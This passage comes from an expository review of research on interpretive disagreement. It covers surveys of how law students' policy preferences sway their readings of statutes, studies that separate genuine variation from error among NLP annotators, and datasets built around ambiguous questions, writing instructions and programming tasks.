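Students could not put their preferences aside when they judged ordinary meaning, although the question told them to. Asking about the drafters was little better. Asking about ordinary readers weakened the effect of preference in all four cases, but the remaining effect was too small to distinguish from zero only in the gun trade case.

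Despite these slopes, policy preference and the form of the question together account for only 12 to 25 per cent of the variation in answers, depending on the case. The share would probably be higher among students who gave their own view of the meaning, since preference affected their answers more. The remaining variation could come from the text, mistakes or guessing, which the regression cannot separate.

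The drafters question also moved answers in one direction. In the recordings case, 79 per cent of students who mildly preferred the defendant thought his reading better fit the ordinary meaning, but only 42 per cent thought it better fit the drafters' intent. Students who preferred the government showed no similar shift. Farnsworth and colleagues suggest that people imagine legislators as keener than themselves to imprison offenders. The fees case, in which nobody faced prison, showed no such shift. A researcher who asks what an instruction's author intended may therefore be partly measuring readers' assumptions about that kind of author.

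### How motive changes the spread

The recordings case shows that the total amount of disagreement can be a poor guide to the effect of motive. Of the students who strongly wanted the government to win, 85 per cent said its reading better fit the ordinary meaning, compared with 11 per cent of those who strongly wanted the defendant to win. When students had to say what ordinary readers would think, the figures were 37 and 40 per cent.

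The percentages below come from the survey, applied to a hypothetical panel split equally between these two camps. When panel members give their own view of the ordinary meaning, two members of the same camp differ 23 per cent of the time and members of opposite camps differ 77 per cent of the time, which averages to 50 per cent over all pairs. When they predict what ordinary readers would think, two members differ 47 per cent of the time, whether they belong to the same camp or opposite camps.

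Changing the question removes nearly all the difference between the camps but reduces the total spread only from 0.50 to 0.47. A researcher who looked at the total alone would conclude that motive hardly mattered. If the panel had come entirely from one camp, its members would have seemed fairly united, at 23 per cent, because they wanted the same outcome. So motive can create disagreement in a mixed panel and hide it in a like-minded one. Recording each reader's preference reveals both effects but not every motive, since a reader may also favour an interpretation out of sympathy for the person it helps.

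Students may also have given these answers because they found the question about ordinary readers hard and guessed, since guesses would not follow their preferences. In the recordings case, the answers split roughly 60 to 40 in both camps, which is close to what guessing would produce. The gun case is better evidence for the researchers' interpretation, because students on both sides of the policy question generally agreed that ordinary readers would choose the defendant's reading, and guessing would not have produced that agreement.

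Farnsworth and colleagues suggest two reasons why the question might work. It may direct people's attention to the conventional meaning of the words rather than the outcome. People may also assume that drafters and judges are sensible and therefore share their views, but think of ordinary readers as a little less perceptive than themselves. The survey doesn't directly support either suggestion, because it recorded students' answers but not how they reached them.

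Students also predicted which reading a court would adopt in the gun and fees cases, and they tended to predict the outcome they wanted. Each step in preference moved the prediction by 0.18 points in the gun case and 0.16 in the fees case. The fees figure is lower than the 0.26 for the question about ordinary readers in the same case, which counts against the researchers' claim that the ordinary-readers question always does best, although the gap is small enough to be sampling error. The researchers also point out that a lawsuit is harder to settle if each side expects the court to agree with it. Motive could then produce both the disagreement in a survey and the later dispute, which is a reason for caution about the last of the five checks, since it favours measures whose spread predicts disputes.

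### What predictions about other readers can measure

Asking a panel which reading ordinary readers would choose can hide disagreement among those readers. Suppose that 60 per cent of ordinary readers would choose the defendant's reading. A panel that knew this would answer, unanimously and correctly, that ordinary readers favour the defendant. The panel's answers would show no spread even though the readers were deeply divided. A better approach would be to ask each panel member what percentage of ordinary readers would choose each reading, which would give an estimate of the split. The 2010 question about whether ordinary readers would agree is closer to this, though it does not call for a number.

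Such predictions are also hard to check. Farnsworth and colleagues considered comparing them with people's own readings of the text, but those readings contain the bias that asking for a prediction is supposed to remove. Readings from people with no stake in the outcome would be a better standard, but the researchers doubt that such people exist. Asking strangers what "using a firearm" means without mentioning a case removes the context along with the motive for bias. The researchers conclude that the ordinary reader is an idealised figure, like the reasonable person in negligence law, and that imagining one helps people concentrate on the words.

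If they are right, the question helps improve one reader's judgment but is a poor substitute for surveying many readers. The answer may also differ from a court's ruling. In the gun case, the students thought ordinary readers would side with the defendant, but the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for the government.

### From students to judges

Students starting law school are not a random sample of the public, and they have little of a judge's training. In earlier rounds of the research, students answered similar questions at the start and end of their first year, and Farnsworth and colleagues found no significant difference. This suggests that a year of legal education does not remove the effect of preference. Those rounds did not include the ordinary-readers question, so they don't show whether its advantage persists after training.

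To study judges, the researchers examined how often each Supreme Court justice voted for the government in criminal cases that divided the Court between 1953 and 2004. Justices' rates in constitutional cases had a correlation of 0.94 with their rates in cases about statutes and other rules. The researchers argue that no known theory of interpretation would lead a judge to vote so similarly on such different texts. However, a justice might hold a general legal principle about who should get the benefit of the doubt in a criminal case, and we cannot distinguish that from a policy preference using the votes alone. The researchers also say that preference is only part of the explanation.

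Martínez (2025), in *Traditional and Computational Canons*, compares judges with readers more directly. The canons in the title are rules of thumb for reading legal texts. One limits a general phrase at the end of a list to things like those already listed. In 1950 the legal scholar Karl Llewellyn argued that in almost any appeal a judge could find two applicable canons that led to opposite results. Critics have since suspected judges of choosing whichever canon supports the outcome they prefer. This suspicion has mattered more since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, which requires judges to find the best reading of an ambiguous statute themselves instead of deferring to a government agency's reasonable reading.

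Martínez collected 180 disputes in which a judge claimed to follow the plain meaning of a text and relied on one interpretive canon over a competing one. In a preregistered experiment, 2,373 lawyers and 4,533 non-lawyers interpreted the disputed words. About three-quarters of participants typically chose the same reading in a given case, and the courts had chosen that reading in about four out of five cases. Lawyers who were paid for accuracy predicted the majority reading about as often as the courts had chosen it, and so did AI models.

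If judges had picked canons only to reach outcomes unrelated to how most people read the words, they would have matched the majority about half the time. Martínez concludes that judges sincerely, if imperfectly, try to follow the text, and the result is good evidence against the view that canons are only a pretext. It is weaker evidence of the courts' skill, because if the majority averages about 75 per cent of participants, a participant chosen at random would also match it about 75 per cent of the time, only slightly less often than the courts did.

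In the remaining fifth of the sample, about 36 disputes, the court called a reading plain that most participants rejected. Even where the court sided with the majority, the text was often not plain to everyone. If every dispute had split 75 to 25, the entropy would be 0.81 bits and two randomly chosen readers would disagree 37.5 per cent of the time. If the splits varied around the same average, the means of both measures would be somewhat lower.

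Readers would presumably agree more often about provisions that nobody has taken to court. The sample also includes only cases in which the judge claimed that the meaning was plain. It therefore excludes cases in which the court said the text was ambiguous, where readers might have been even more divided.

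## Telling real variation from error among human annotators

In the law-student surveys, policy preference and the form of the question explained only part of the variation in answers. The rest could have come from the statutes, from mistakes or from guessing. Researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language, have developed ways to separate these sources because they train and test AI models on labels that human annotators assign. When annotators disagreed, researchers usually treated the majority's label as correct and the rest as noise. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, proposed the term "human label variation" for differences between labels that are each plausible, as opposed to errors such as slips of attention. She prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because the latter implies that the different answers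 cannot all be right.

Much of the evidence comes from a task called natural language inference. An annotator reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). If a woman is standing on a beach, it follows that she is outside, but not that she has brown hair.

Deciding whether a rule covers a case is a similar task. For example, the premise could be "the user wants the old reports deleted" and the hypothesis "the user wants last quarter's drafts deleted." A label of entailment would mean that the instruction covers the drafts, contradiction would mean that it excludes them, and neutral would mean that its wording does not settle the question. The tasks differ because annotators rely on ordinary language and common knowledge, while someone applying a rule may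 also have to follow other rules. Annotators also seldom have a stake in the answer, so the motives that swayed the law students should matter less.

### Large panels and two-peaked answers

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, tested whether disagreement persists as more people answer. They took 100 sentence pairs from each of five existing collections and showed each pair to 50 people recruited online. Raters used a slider to rate how likely the second sentence was, given the first. After the researchers removed unreliable raters and pairs with too few usable ratings, 496 pairs remained, with an average of 39 ratings each. People use sliders differently, so they rescaled the ratings to give each person the same average and spread within a batch.

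If disagreement is only noise, the ratings of a pair should scatter around one true answer in a single bell curve, which would be wider for a difficult pair. If raters are divided between two readings, the ratings should form two peaks. To tell these patterns apart, the researchers set aside ten ratings of each pair and fitted two models to the rest, one with a single bell curve and one that could combine several. They then compared how well each model predicted the ten ratings. They used separate ratings for this test because a model with several curves can fit stray ratings by giving them their own peak, which won't help predict new ratings.

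Suppose half the raters cluster around −1 and half around +1, with a standard deviation of 0.3 in each cluster. The best single curve is centred on 0, where hardly anybody answered, and it gives a new rating of +1 a probability density of 0.24. A model with two peaks gives that rating a density of 0.66, so it predicts it much better.

Most pairs had only one peak, but in 20 per cent a second peak carried more than a fifth of the weight. Extra peaks generally improved the model's predictions where it used them. Raters of one such pair disagreed about whether swatting something has to be forceful. In another, they seemed to disagree about whether a person who "confesses" something must be telling the truth. Plank cites the study as finding plausible variation in at least 20 per cent of its data.

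Two peaks in the ratings show that a division among annotators is repeatable, but one group may share a misconception, for instance about the word "swat". The researchers excluded 14 people whose ratings correlated poorly with other people's. If some of them held a consistent minority view, the study slightly understates the variation.

In 2020, Nie, Zhou and Bansal published a larger collection, ChaosNLI, with 100 labels for each of about 3,000 items. *VARIERR NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) reports that on most of these items the variation persisted as more labels were collected. But Nie and colleagues had chosen items on which earlier annotators did not agree well, so their results are better evidence of whether disagreement persists than of how common it is.

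### Splits in small panels

Few projects can afford 50 annotators per item. Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, warn that standard tests for two peaks are unreliable with about five. They propose a simpler measure for ratings on a scale, the opposition index:

index = 2 × min(P_low, P_high) × (1 − P_mid)

The three shares are the proportions of annotators who choose the low, middle and high parts of the scale. The index is 1 when the panel divides evenly between the two ends and 0 when either end gets no ratings. In one example, a comment condemned men who insult their girlfriends and quoted the insults. Three annotators rated it 0 (not offensive) and two rated it 2 (offensive), which gives an index of 0.8.

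Variance, the usual measure of spread for ratings, can rank items differently than the index does. On a scale from 0 to 4, the ratings 1, 1, 1, 3 and 3 have a variance of 1.2, and the ratings 0, 2, 2, 2 and 4 have a variance of 2.0. The index reverses the order, at 0.8 for the first set and 0.16 for the second, because most of the second panel chose the middle. But a single careless annotator can still change the index a lot. If four people answer 0 and one answers 4 by accident, the index is 0.4. The index is therefore better for finding items that should get more annotators than for proving that a split is real.

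Zhang and Çöltekin also trained models to predict the variance in a comment's offensiveness, hatefulness or toxicity ratings from its text alone. The best rank correlations with the actual variance ranged from 0.31 to 0.45 across the three datasets. Purely random variance couldn't be predicted from the text, so some of it must depend on the text. The correlations don't show whether comments with high variance have several defensible readings or are just easy to get wrong.

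### Three causes of disagreement

*Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (Jiang and de Marneffe, 2022) traces disagreement to three causes: uncertainty in what the sentences mean, underspecified guidelines, and the behaviour of annotators. It builds on Aroyo and Welty's 2015 framework, which located the causes in the sentences, the labels and the annotators. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) similarly lists data, task and annotator factors, and separates systematic from random variation. It adds that the causes can interact, for instance when different groups interpret an ambiguous sentence differently.

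Only uncertainty about meaning concerns the instruction being measured. Underspecified guidelines are a fault in the researcher's question. Natural language inference has this problem because its usual definition asks whether a typical reader would infer that the hypothesis is "most likely true", without saying how likely that is. Two annotators can understand both sentences the same way and still choose different labels because one of them wants near certainty. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski avoided this difficulty by using a slider, but they kept their instructions brief so that judgments would be natural, which left raters to decide how much background knowledge to apply. Readers of the folder instruction might similarly agree about its words but differ over whether "comply" means following its letter or its purpose.

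*From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) argues that researchers should treat disagreement as a sign of coexisting interpretations and have models represent them. That is reasonable when annotators disagree about meaning, but if the guidelines or careless annotators caused the disagreement, there may be only one interpretation to represent.

### Labels, reasons and second thoughts

Weber-Genzel and colleagues used annotators' reasons to separate variation from error. Their dataset, VariErr, contains 500 items drawn at random from part of ChaosNLI. Four annotators, all master's students in computational linguistics or members of the research team, annotated every item. In the first round, each annotator either gave an item one or more labels, with a one-sentence explanation for each, or answered "I don't know". This produced 1,933 label-explanation pairs.

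The second round began at least a month later. Each annotator saw all the pairs for an item, including their own, without names, and judged whether each explanation made sense for its label. A pair is self-validated if its writer accepts it in this round, and peer-validated if at least two of the other three annotators do. A label counts as an error if none of the annotators who gave it still accepts their own explanation.

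In one item about newspaper preprints, a kind of advertising insert, the premise was that low marginal costs meant a newspaper might charge as little as 5 or 6 cents apiece. The hypothesis was that preprints can cost as much as $5.

| Label | Writer's reason | Who accepted it later |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Annotator 4: five dollars for a piece of newspaper | Nobody |
| Neutral | Annotator 1: the text gives only the lowest price | All four |
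| Neutral | Annotator 3: the text gives no maximum price | All four |
| Contradiction | Annotator 2: the text says 5 or 6 cents, not $5 | Annotators 3 and 4 |

The raw labels have an entropy of 1.5 bits, close to the maximum of 1.58 for three options. But in self-validation, annotators 2 and 4 rejected their own explanations, which leaves only "neutral" and reduces the entropy to zero. In peer validation, two of annotator 2's three peers accepted the contradiction. That leaves two labels for neutral and one for contradiction, so the entropy is 0.92 bits. Annotator 2 seems to have been right to reject the contradiction, since a lowest price of 5 cents does not rule out a price of $5. Peers can be more lenient towards an explanation than the person who wrote it.

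On another item, two labels remained after the second round. The premise was that students of human misery can "savor" its sadness, and the hypothesis was that they will be delighted to see how sad it is. Annotator 2 chose entailment because "savor" implies delight. Annotators 1 and 3 chose neutral because the students might not be delighted. Annotator 4 chose contradiction because "savor" means to understand, but later withdrew that label. Annotator 1 also rejected neutral and accepted annotator 2's explanation. In the end, two people accepted entailment and two accepted neutral. The contradiction label came from a mistake about what "savor" means, but the other two reflect a difference over how much pleasure the word implies.

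| Stage | Distinct labels across 500 items | Labels per item | Agreement (Krippendorff's α) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 878 | 1.76 | 0.35 |
| After self-validation | 749 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| After peer validation | 642 | 1.28 | 0.69 |

Krippendorff's α is a measure related to kappa that allows several labels per person. Self-validation removed 129 of the 878 labels (about 15 per cent), including 25 per cent of the contradictions and 20 per cent of the entailments, but only 6 per cent of the neutral labels. Peer validation raises agreement almost by definition, because it removes labels that other annotators reject. The rise after self-validation is more informative, because each annotator could remove only their own labels.

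Annotators can withdraw a label for reasons other than error. They saw everyone's explanations before judging their own, so some may have found another argument more convincing or followed what seemed to be the majority. Others may have kept a label that was a mistake. The 15 per cent is also not a general error rate, because ChaosNLI contains only items that had already divided annotators.

### Two definitions of truth

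Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, reanalysed VariErr with a statistical model from survey research and psychological testing. The model represents the tendency of annotator i to label item j correctly on occasion t as a sum:

Y*ᵢⱼₜ = μⱼ + βⱼ + ρᵢ + σᵢⱼₜ

Here μⱼ is the item's true label, βⱼ its difficulty, ρᵢ the annotator's stable tendencies, and σᵢⱼₜ passing influences such as tiredness. If people can hold different defensible readings, μⱼ becomes μⱼ + δᵢⱼ, where δᵢⱼ is the annotator's lasting departure from the shared reading. A logistic function converts the sum into a probability. The researchers then estimate how much of the variation in errors comes from differences between items, from differences between annotators, and from neither.

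The results depend on what counts as an error. Under global truth, each item has one correct label, the one whose explanations received the most approvals in the second round, and every other label is wrong. Under individual truth, an annotator is wrong only if they later reject their own explanation. For the "savor" item, the neutral explanations received four approvals in total and the entailment explanation received two, so entailment is an error under global truth even if the annotator who chose it still accepts their own explanation.

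| Annotator | First label | Still accepts own reason? | Global truth | Individual truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Neutral | No | Correct | Error |
| 2 | Entailment | Yes | Error | Correct |
| 3 | Neutral | Yes | Correct | Correct |
| 4 | Contradiction | No | Error | Error |

Both definitions yield two errors, but they give different results for annotators 1 and 2. Over the whole dataset, the variance under global truth was 0.55 between items and 0.09 between annotators. Under individual truth, it was almost zero between items and 1.41 between annotators. The residual variance in a logistic model is conventionally π²/3, or about 3.29, so items account for about 14 per cent of the variation under global truth and annotators for 2 per cent. Under individual truth, annotators account for 30 per cent and items for almost none. Most of the variation is residual in both cases.

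Global truth counts a defensible minority label as an error, so items with more than one defensible label collect errors and look difficult. Individual truth does not count such labels as errors, but it depends on how often people reject their own explanations, which may reflect temperament as well as accuracy. An annotator who never admits a mistake would have a perfect score. With only four annotators, one stubborn or unusually self-critical person could greatly affect the estimate.

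Chew and colleagues also marked an item as ambiguous if annotators had accepted more than one label for it. The odds of an error were about nine times higher on ambiguous items under global truth, but about a third lower under individual truth. Both results follow partly from the definition of ambiguity, because a second accepted label is automatically an error under global truth, and ambiguous items are those with several labels that annotators accepted on review. The results therefore do not independently confirm that ambiguity causes disagreement.

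Chew and colleagues conclude that individual truth describes the dataset better, partly because of a third model of who accepts whose explanations. They had proposed that if people really read items differently, the variance between writers and between writer-judge pairs should be much larger than the variance between items. But the estimates were 0.02 for writers, 0.23 for pairs and 0.94 for items, which does not fit that prediction. The largest variance, 1.16, was between judges. It reflects how readily each person accepts explanations in general, and a strict judge may still read the items the same way as a lenient one. The 0.23 does suggest that some pairs of annotators think alike, but the researchers acknowledge that a shared shortcut or shared training could produce the same pattern.

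### Asking the same people again

The second of the five checks, a retest, can distinguish cases that look the same in a single round of labels. Suppose 70 per cent of annotators choose entailment and 30 per cent choose neutral. If everyone has a settled view, they will all repeat their answer. If instead each person has a 70 per cent chance of choosing entailment each time, only 58 per cent will repeat their answer (0.7² + 0.3²).

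The second round of VariErr was partly a retest. After a month or more, annotators accepted 1,712 of their own 1,933 explanations, or 89 per cent. This figure does not measure how often they would have repeated their labels, because they judged written explanations instead of labelling the items afresh. Accepting a written reason may be easier than arriving at it again, and the annotators had also read the reasons given by others.

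Chew and colleagues report a small variance of 0.05 between "trials", but their two trials are two ways of scoring the same annotation, not repeated annotations. One compares the label with the global truth, and the other also considers whether the writer still accepts the explanation. On the "savor" item, the second method oddly scores annotator 4 as correct, because it counts no error when a label differs from the global truth and its writer has rejected it. The variance between trials therefore measures how much the scoring methods differ, and is little evidence of whether people are consistent. Chew and colleagues note that few datasets combine repeated measurements with validation rounds, and recommend that future projects collect repeated judgments.

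### Adding context and adding guidelines

*Judgment Sieve* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) tested two ways of reducing uncertainty. Chen and Zhang distinguished one reader's doubt from disagreement between readers, as Farnsworth and colleagues did in their work on statutes. Each annotator marked a range of acceptable ratings instead of a single point. The average width of the ranges measures individual doubt, which Chen and Zhang call ambiguity. They measured disagreement by how much less the ranges overlap than randomly placed ranges of the same widths would.

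Suppose two annotators each mark a range on a scale from 0 to 1. If one marks 0.2 to 0.4 and the other 0.6 to 0.8, both are fairly sure, but they oppose each other. The average width is 0.2, and the ranges do not overlap. Chance would give an overlap of 0.2, so disagreement is 0.2. If both mark 0.2 to 0.8, they are unsure in the same way. The average width is 0.6, and the ranges overlap completely, which counts as an overlap of 1. Chance would give 0.6, so disagreement is −0.4.

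In the experiment, annotators rated 50 pairs of words for similarity and 50 Wikipedia comments for toxicity. One group saw additional context, either an example sentence for each word or the comment the writer was replying to. Another group saw guidelines that other people had written after discussing their disagreements about the items. A third group saw neither.

Context reduced doubt by 21.4 per cent for the tenth of word pairs that had caused the most doubt, and by 25.7 per cent for the equivalent tenth of comments. Guidelines reduced disagreement by 22.2 per cent for the most disputed tenth of word pairs and by 11.2 per cent for the most disputed tenth of comments. Each tenth is only five of 50 items, and items selected for extreme scores tend to be less extreme when measured again. But this tendency should appear with either treatment, and only context significantly reduced doubt, while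 only guidelines significantly reduced disagreement. The effects are probably real, although their size is uncertain.

Across all 50 items, context again reduced doubt, but average disagreement rose by 2.06 per cent for word pairs and 3.54 per cent for comments. Neither increase was significant by the researchers' standard. Guidelines had no significant overall effect. In a simulation that added context or guidelines only to the items that seemed to need them, both doubt and disagreement fell on average, but not significantly.

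Pavlick and Kwiatkowski also found that context does not reliably produce agreement. When people compared two single words, then two sentences containing the words, then a paragraph and a sentence, the average variance of their ratings rose from 0.34 to 0.41 to 0.56. In one example, people generally agreed that boating may or may not involve picnicking, but after reading a paragraph about boating on a particular canal, one group leaned towards contradiction and a smaller group stayed near neutral. Fatigue from reading longer texts could explain the higher variance, but it should not split the ratings into separate peaks. The evidence for separate peaks was also stronger with sentences and paragraphs than with single words.

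The two studies are compatible if context makes each person more certain of an interpretation without leading everyone to the same one. For example, more background about the folder of reports might make every reader more confident and the panel more divided. A researcher who measures only disagreement would then miss the increase in confidence.

Only some of these reductions point to gaps in the original tasks. The comment being replied to had always been part of the situation, so annotators who became surer after seeing it had only lacked information. But when a word had several senses, Chen and Zhang chose one at random for the example sentence, so the sentence settled a question that the original task had left open. The guidelines also added rules, such as counting opposites like light and dark as similar. If annotators agree more after reading that rule, the original instruction to rate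 similarity had probably left the point open. The guidelines had gaps too. Under another rule, words in a "natural progression" are more similar, and people can disagree about what counts as one.

### Disagreement and error in preference data

Developers train AI models partly on people's preferences between two responses to the same prompt. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two datasets of these preferences, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, each with at least three annotators per pair of responses. They counted preferences as diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better and at least one had more than a slight preference. Preferences diverged on 39 per cent of MultiPref's 10,000 pairs and 24 per cent of HelpSteer2's 12,000, or about 31 per cent overall.

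The researchers developed ten categories of causes from a sample of diverging cases. Three of the researchers then classified 50 new cases from each collection. The figures below overlap because a case could have several causes, and they exclude the categories for refusals.

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
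| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in the responses | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues report that factors such as complexity, length and underspecified prompts influenced more than 75 per cent of disagreements. The remaining quarter cannot all be assumed to be annotator mistakes, because the "errors" in the table are faults in the AI responses, such as invented facts. An annotator made a mistake if they overlooked such a fault, but not if they noticed it and thought it unimportant. The table has no category for inattention or for clicking the wrong button. The figures are good evidence that disagreement often has understandable causes, but they do not measure how often annotators made mistakes.

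The row for underspecified prompts is the most relevant to instructions. One prompt asked the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response described the server in the first person, and the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input. Annotators who preferred different responses may have understood the request differently. Most of the other causes concern taste. Two people can agree that a user wants advice about a necklace but prefer answers of different lengths. The prompt leaves the length open, just as "enough" bananas leaves the number open, so their preferences show which length each would choose. Counting every diverging preference as a different reading of the prompt would greatly exaggerate how often people misunderstand each other.

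### Which of the five checks each design meets

| Study | More readers | Same readers again | Review of reasons | Clarification | Later disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pavlick and Kwiatkowski | Yes | No | No | Context only; spread rose | No |
| Nie and colleagues | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Weber-Genzel and colleagues | No | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| Chen and Zhang | No | No | No | Yes | No |
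| Zhang and colleagues | No | No | Partly, by researchers | No | No |

Chew and colleagues reanalyse VariErr, so their study meets the same checks as that dataset.

Each VariErr item already had 100 labels from ChaosNLI, so large panels can be compared with reviews of reasons. Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked the 878 first-round labels by how few of those 100 people had chosen them. Among the 100 rarest labels, 35 were errors by the annotators' own later judgment, compared with about 15 in a random selection of 100. Approval by the three other annotators was a better guide, with 47 errors among the 100 least-approved labels. OpenAI's GPT-4 did almost as well, with 46, when it judged the written explanations. A rare label is therefore more likely than average to be a mistake, but deleting the 100 rarest would also remove 65 that an annotator still judged valid.

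## Datasets built with known alternative readings

The Bayes calculations for spread and gaps used assumed rates of reader disagreement for instructions with and without gaps. To estimate these rates, a researcher needs items of both kinds and must be able to tell them apart without relying on disagreement. VariErr is unsuitable because its labels come from the same annotators whose disagreement it records.

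Sorting items into the wrong group makes disagreement look like a weaker sign of a gap than it is. Suppose readers disagree about 80 per cent of instructions with a gap and 30 per cent of those without. If one item in five in each group belongs in the other, the researcher will observe rates of 70 and 40 per cent.

Researchers have built datasets with known alternative readings by asking people to list the ways an item can be read, by deleting a detail from a complete instruction, and by asking people to rate how well specified a text is.

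### Lists of readings for questions and sentences

*AmbigQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020) collected answers to 14,042 questions that people had typed into Google. One question is when the film *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* came out. The film premiered in London on 4 November 2001 and opened in cinemas on 16 November, so both dates are defensible, though the question looks clear until someone researches it.

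The annotators were crowdworkers who had passed a qualifying test, not subject experts. They searched Wikipedia for every plausible answer and rewrote the question once for each answer, so that only that answer would be correct. Two workers searched separately for answers to the questions reserved for developing and testing models, and a third reviewed their lists. One worker searched for answers to each question in the much larger training set, without review. Workers found several answers for 51 per cent of the development questions but only 47 per cent of the training questions, a difference Min and colleagues attribute to a single worker missing more answers.

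The two workers' lists had an average F1 score of 60.8 per cent. F1 is twice the number of shared answers divided by the total length of both lists, so lists of two and three answers with two in common score 80 per cent. This overlap gives a rough estimate of how many answers both workers missed, much as ecologists use the overlap between two catches to estimate how many animals they have not caught. If all the listed answers were valid, and both workers searched independently and found equally many, each would have found about 61 per cent of the valid answers, and together they would have found about 85 per cent (1 − 0.39²). Workers probably miss the same obscure readings, which would make the true coverage lower than this, but some of the mismatches may be invalid answers, which would make it higher.

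Some lists are deliberately incomplete. For questions such as when the new season of a television series comes out, workers covered at most the three most recent events. Other lists are long. *ASQA* (2022), which builds on the same data, reports 7,207 questions that at least one annotator found ambiguous, with 2 to 46 readings each.

In *What Is a Clarification?*, Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026) describe the original answer lists as often incomplete or noisy, and they curated 100 questions with more reliable lists. They asked OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for all the plausible answers to each question, then compared its answers with the listed answers it could give once the question was clarified. The average F1 was 68 per cent on the curated questions and 47 per cent on 1,000 of the original ones. Errors in the original lists may not explain the whole gap, because the two sets contain different questions,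 but a researcher who used only those lists could seriously underrate a model.

Even a complete list of a question's readings does not show how many answers a particular model can give. Tang and colleagues use the example of who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*, which was Sterling Holloway in the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson in the 2016 film. A model with information about only one film will give the same answer every time because it lacks information about the other, so the item is a poor test of whether the model's answers vary when a question is unclear.

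AmbiEnt, the dataset introduced in *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity*, applies the same idea to sentences. Linguists annotated its 1,645 examples, each of which pairs two sentences, and identified ambiguity by its effect on whether the first sentence implies the second. For instance, "clean up the old reports and spreadsheets" implies that the agent should clean up new spreadsheets if "old" applies only to the reports, but not if it applies to both. This gives a definite criterion for separate readings, but it misses differences in meaning that don't affect whether the second sentence follows.

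Crowdworkers accepted 90 per cent of the dataset's own rewordings of its ambiguous sentences, and 32 per cent of those written by GPT-4, a leading model at the time. The 90 per cent figure is good evidence that the listed readings are real, but it doesn't show that the linguists found all of them, because the crowdworkers only judged the rewordings they were given.

### Missing information in writing instructions

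*AmbigNLG* (Niwa and Iso, 2024) studies instructions to write a text, such as a summary or a title. It defines an instruction as ambiguous if some valid outputs are not what the user wants. This definition is broad, since almost any request for writing permits texts that the user would not want.

After examining 100 instructions, Niwa and Iso settled on six categories of missing information. The table shows how they would complete the instruction "Write a summary about climate change", and how often each category applied in the 2,000 examples they used for evaluation.

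| Missing information | Example of an added detail | Share of examples |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Climate change has natural and human causes | 34.6% |
| Keywords | Include "global warming" | 38.6% |
| Length | Use 10 to 20 words | 18.5% |
| Structure | Begin with a brief definition, then give causes | 5.9% |
| Style | Write persuasively | 1.6% |
| Theme | Concentrate on the effects of human activity | 27.7% |

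Models did much of the annotation. For most categories, a version of GPT-3.5 trained on the researchers' own examples proposed the added details. It had access to one reference text that represented what the user wanted. The researchers kept a detail only if GPT-4 judged that it made the instruction clearer and adding it brought GPT-4's outputs significantly closer to the reference text.

The second condition excludes details that the model would have guessed anyway, which is an advantage over just deleting words. But the researchers measured closeness by shared word sequences, and a request for a persuasive style may change a text greatly without increasing its overlap with the reference. The 1.6 per cent for style is therefore poor evidence that users usually specify style.

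Niwa and Iso also tested whether the added details made outputs less varied. They sampled 20 outputs per instruction from each of four models and measured how similar the outputs were to one another. The details increased similarity in all four models, whereas a generic addition increased it in only one. We would expect this result if the original instructions had left those details open. However, the researchers had selected details that pulled outputs towards a single text, so the result is not independent confirmation.

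### Programming tasks with added defects

Programming tasks make it easier to see what a model took an instruction to mean, because researchers can run the code. Larbi, Bouyousfi and colleagues (2025), in *When Prompts Go Wrong*, altered the tasks in two standard collections, MBPP (974 short Python problems) and HumanEval (164). GPT-4 rewrote each description in an ambiguous, an incomplete and a contradictory version, following rules for each type. One MBPP task changed as follows:

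| Version | Description |
|---|---|
| Original | "Write a function to get the n smallest items from a dataset." |
| Ambiguous | "Write a function to select the smallest of a data group." |
| Incomplete | "Write a function to get items from a dataset." |
| Contradictory | The original, with "but return one item only" added |

Five researchers reviewed all the altered descriptions. They judged 85 per cent to be realistic and 93 per cent to contain the intended defect. The team then edited the rejected descriptions by hand until the reviewers accepted them.

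Some of the published examples have doubtful labels. One HumanEval task asks for a function that swaps uppercase and lowercase letters. Its "ambiguous" version says that letters that "normally stand tall now crouch", and vice versa. The wording is odd, but a second sensible meaning is hard to find. Another task asks for a function that joins a list of strings into one string. Its "incomplete" version drops the function's signature and examples but still states that requirement in full. If careful readers agree on what these descriptions mean, the labels are at fault, not a measure based on disagreement.

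The researchers kept the original tests, so a program passes only if it does what the original description specified. On HumanEval, GPT-4's first attempt passed for 73.8 per cent of the original tasks, 45.1 per cent of the incomplete ones, 34.8 per cent of the ambiguous ones and 6.7 per cent of the contradictory ones. The pass rate on incomplete tasks suggests that many of the missing details were easy to guess, or that the tasks were in GPT-4's training data.

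The very low figure for contradictory tasks comes partly from the dataset's design. In the example above, no program can return both n items and one item unless n is 1. The tests pass a program that ignores the added clause and fail one that follows it, though the description gives no reason to prefer either.

In *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness*, Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026) show how the rest of a description can supply a deleted detail. They altered HumanEval tasks and longer programming contest problems, which come with constraints and worked examples. One contest problem asks for the smallest sum of n distinct positive integers, no two of which add up to k. The altered version deletes "distinct positive" but keeps an example in which n is 5, k is 4 and the answer is 18.

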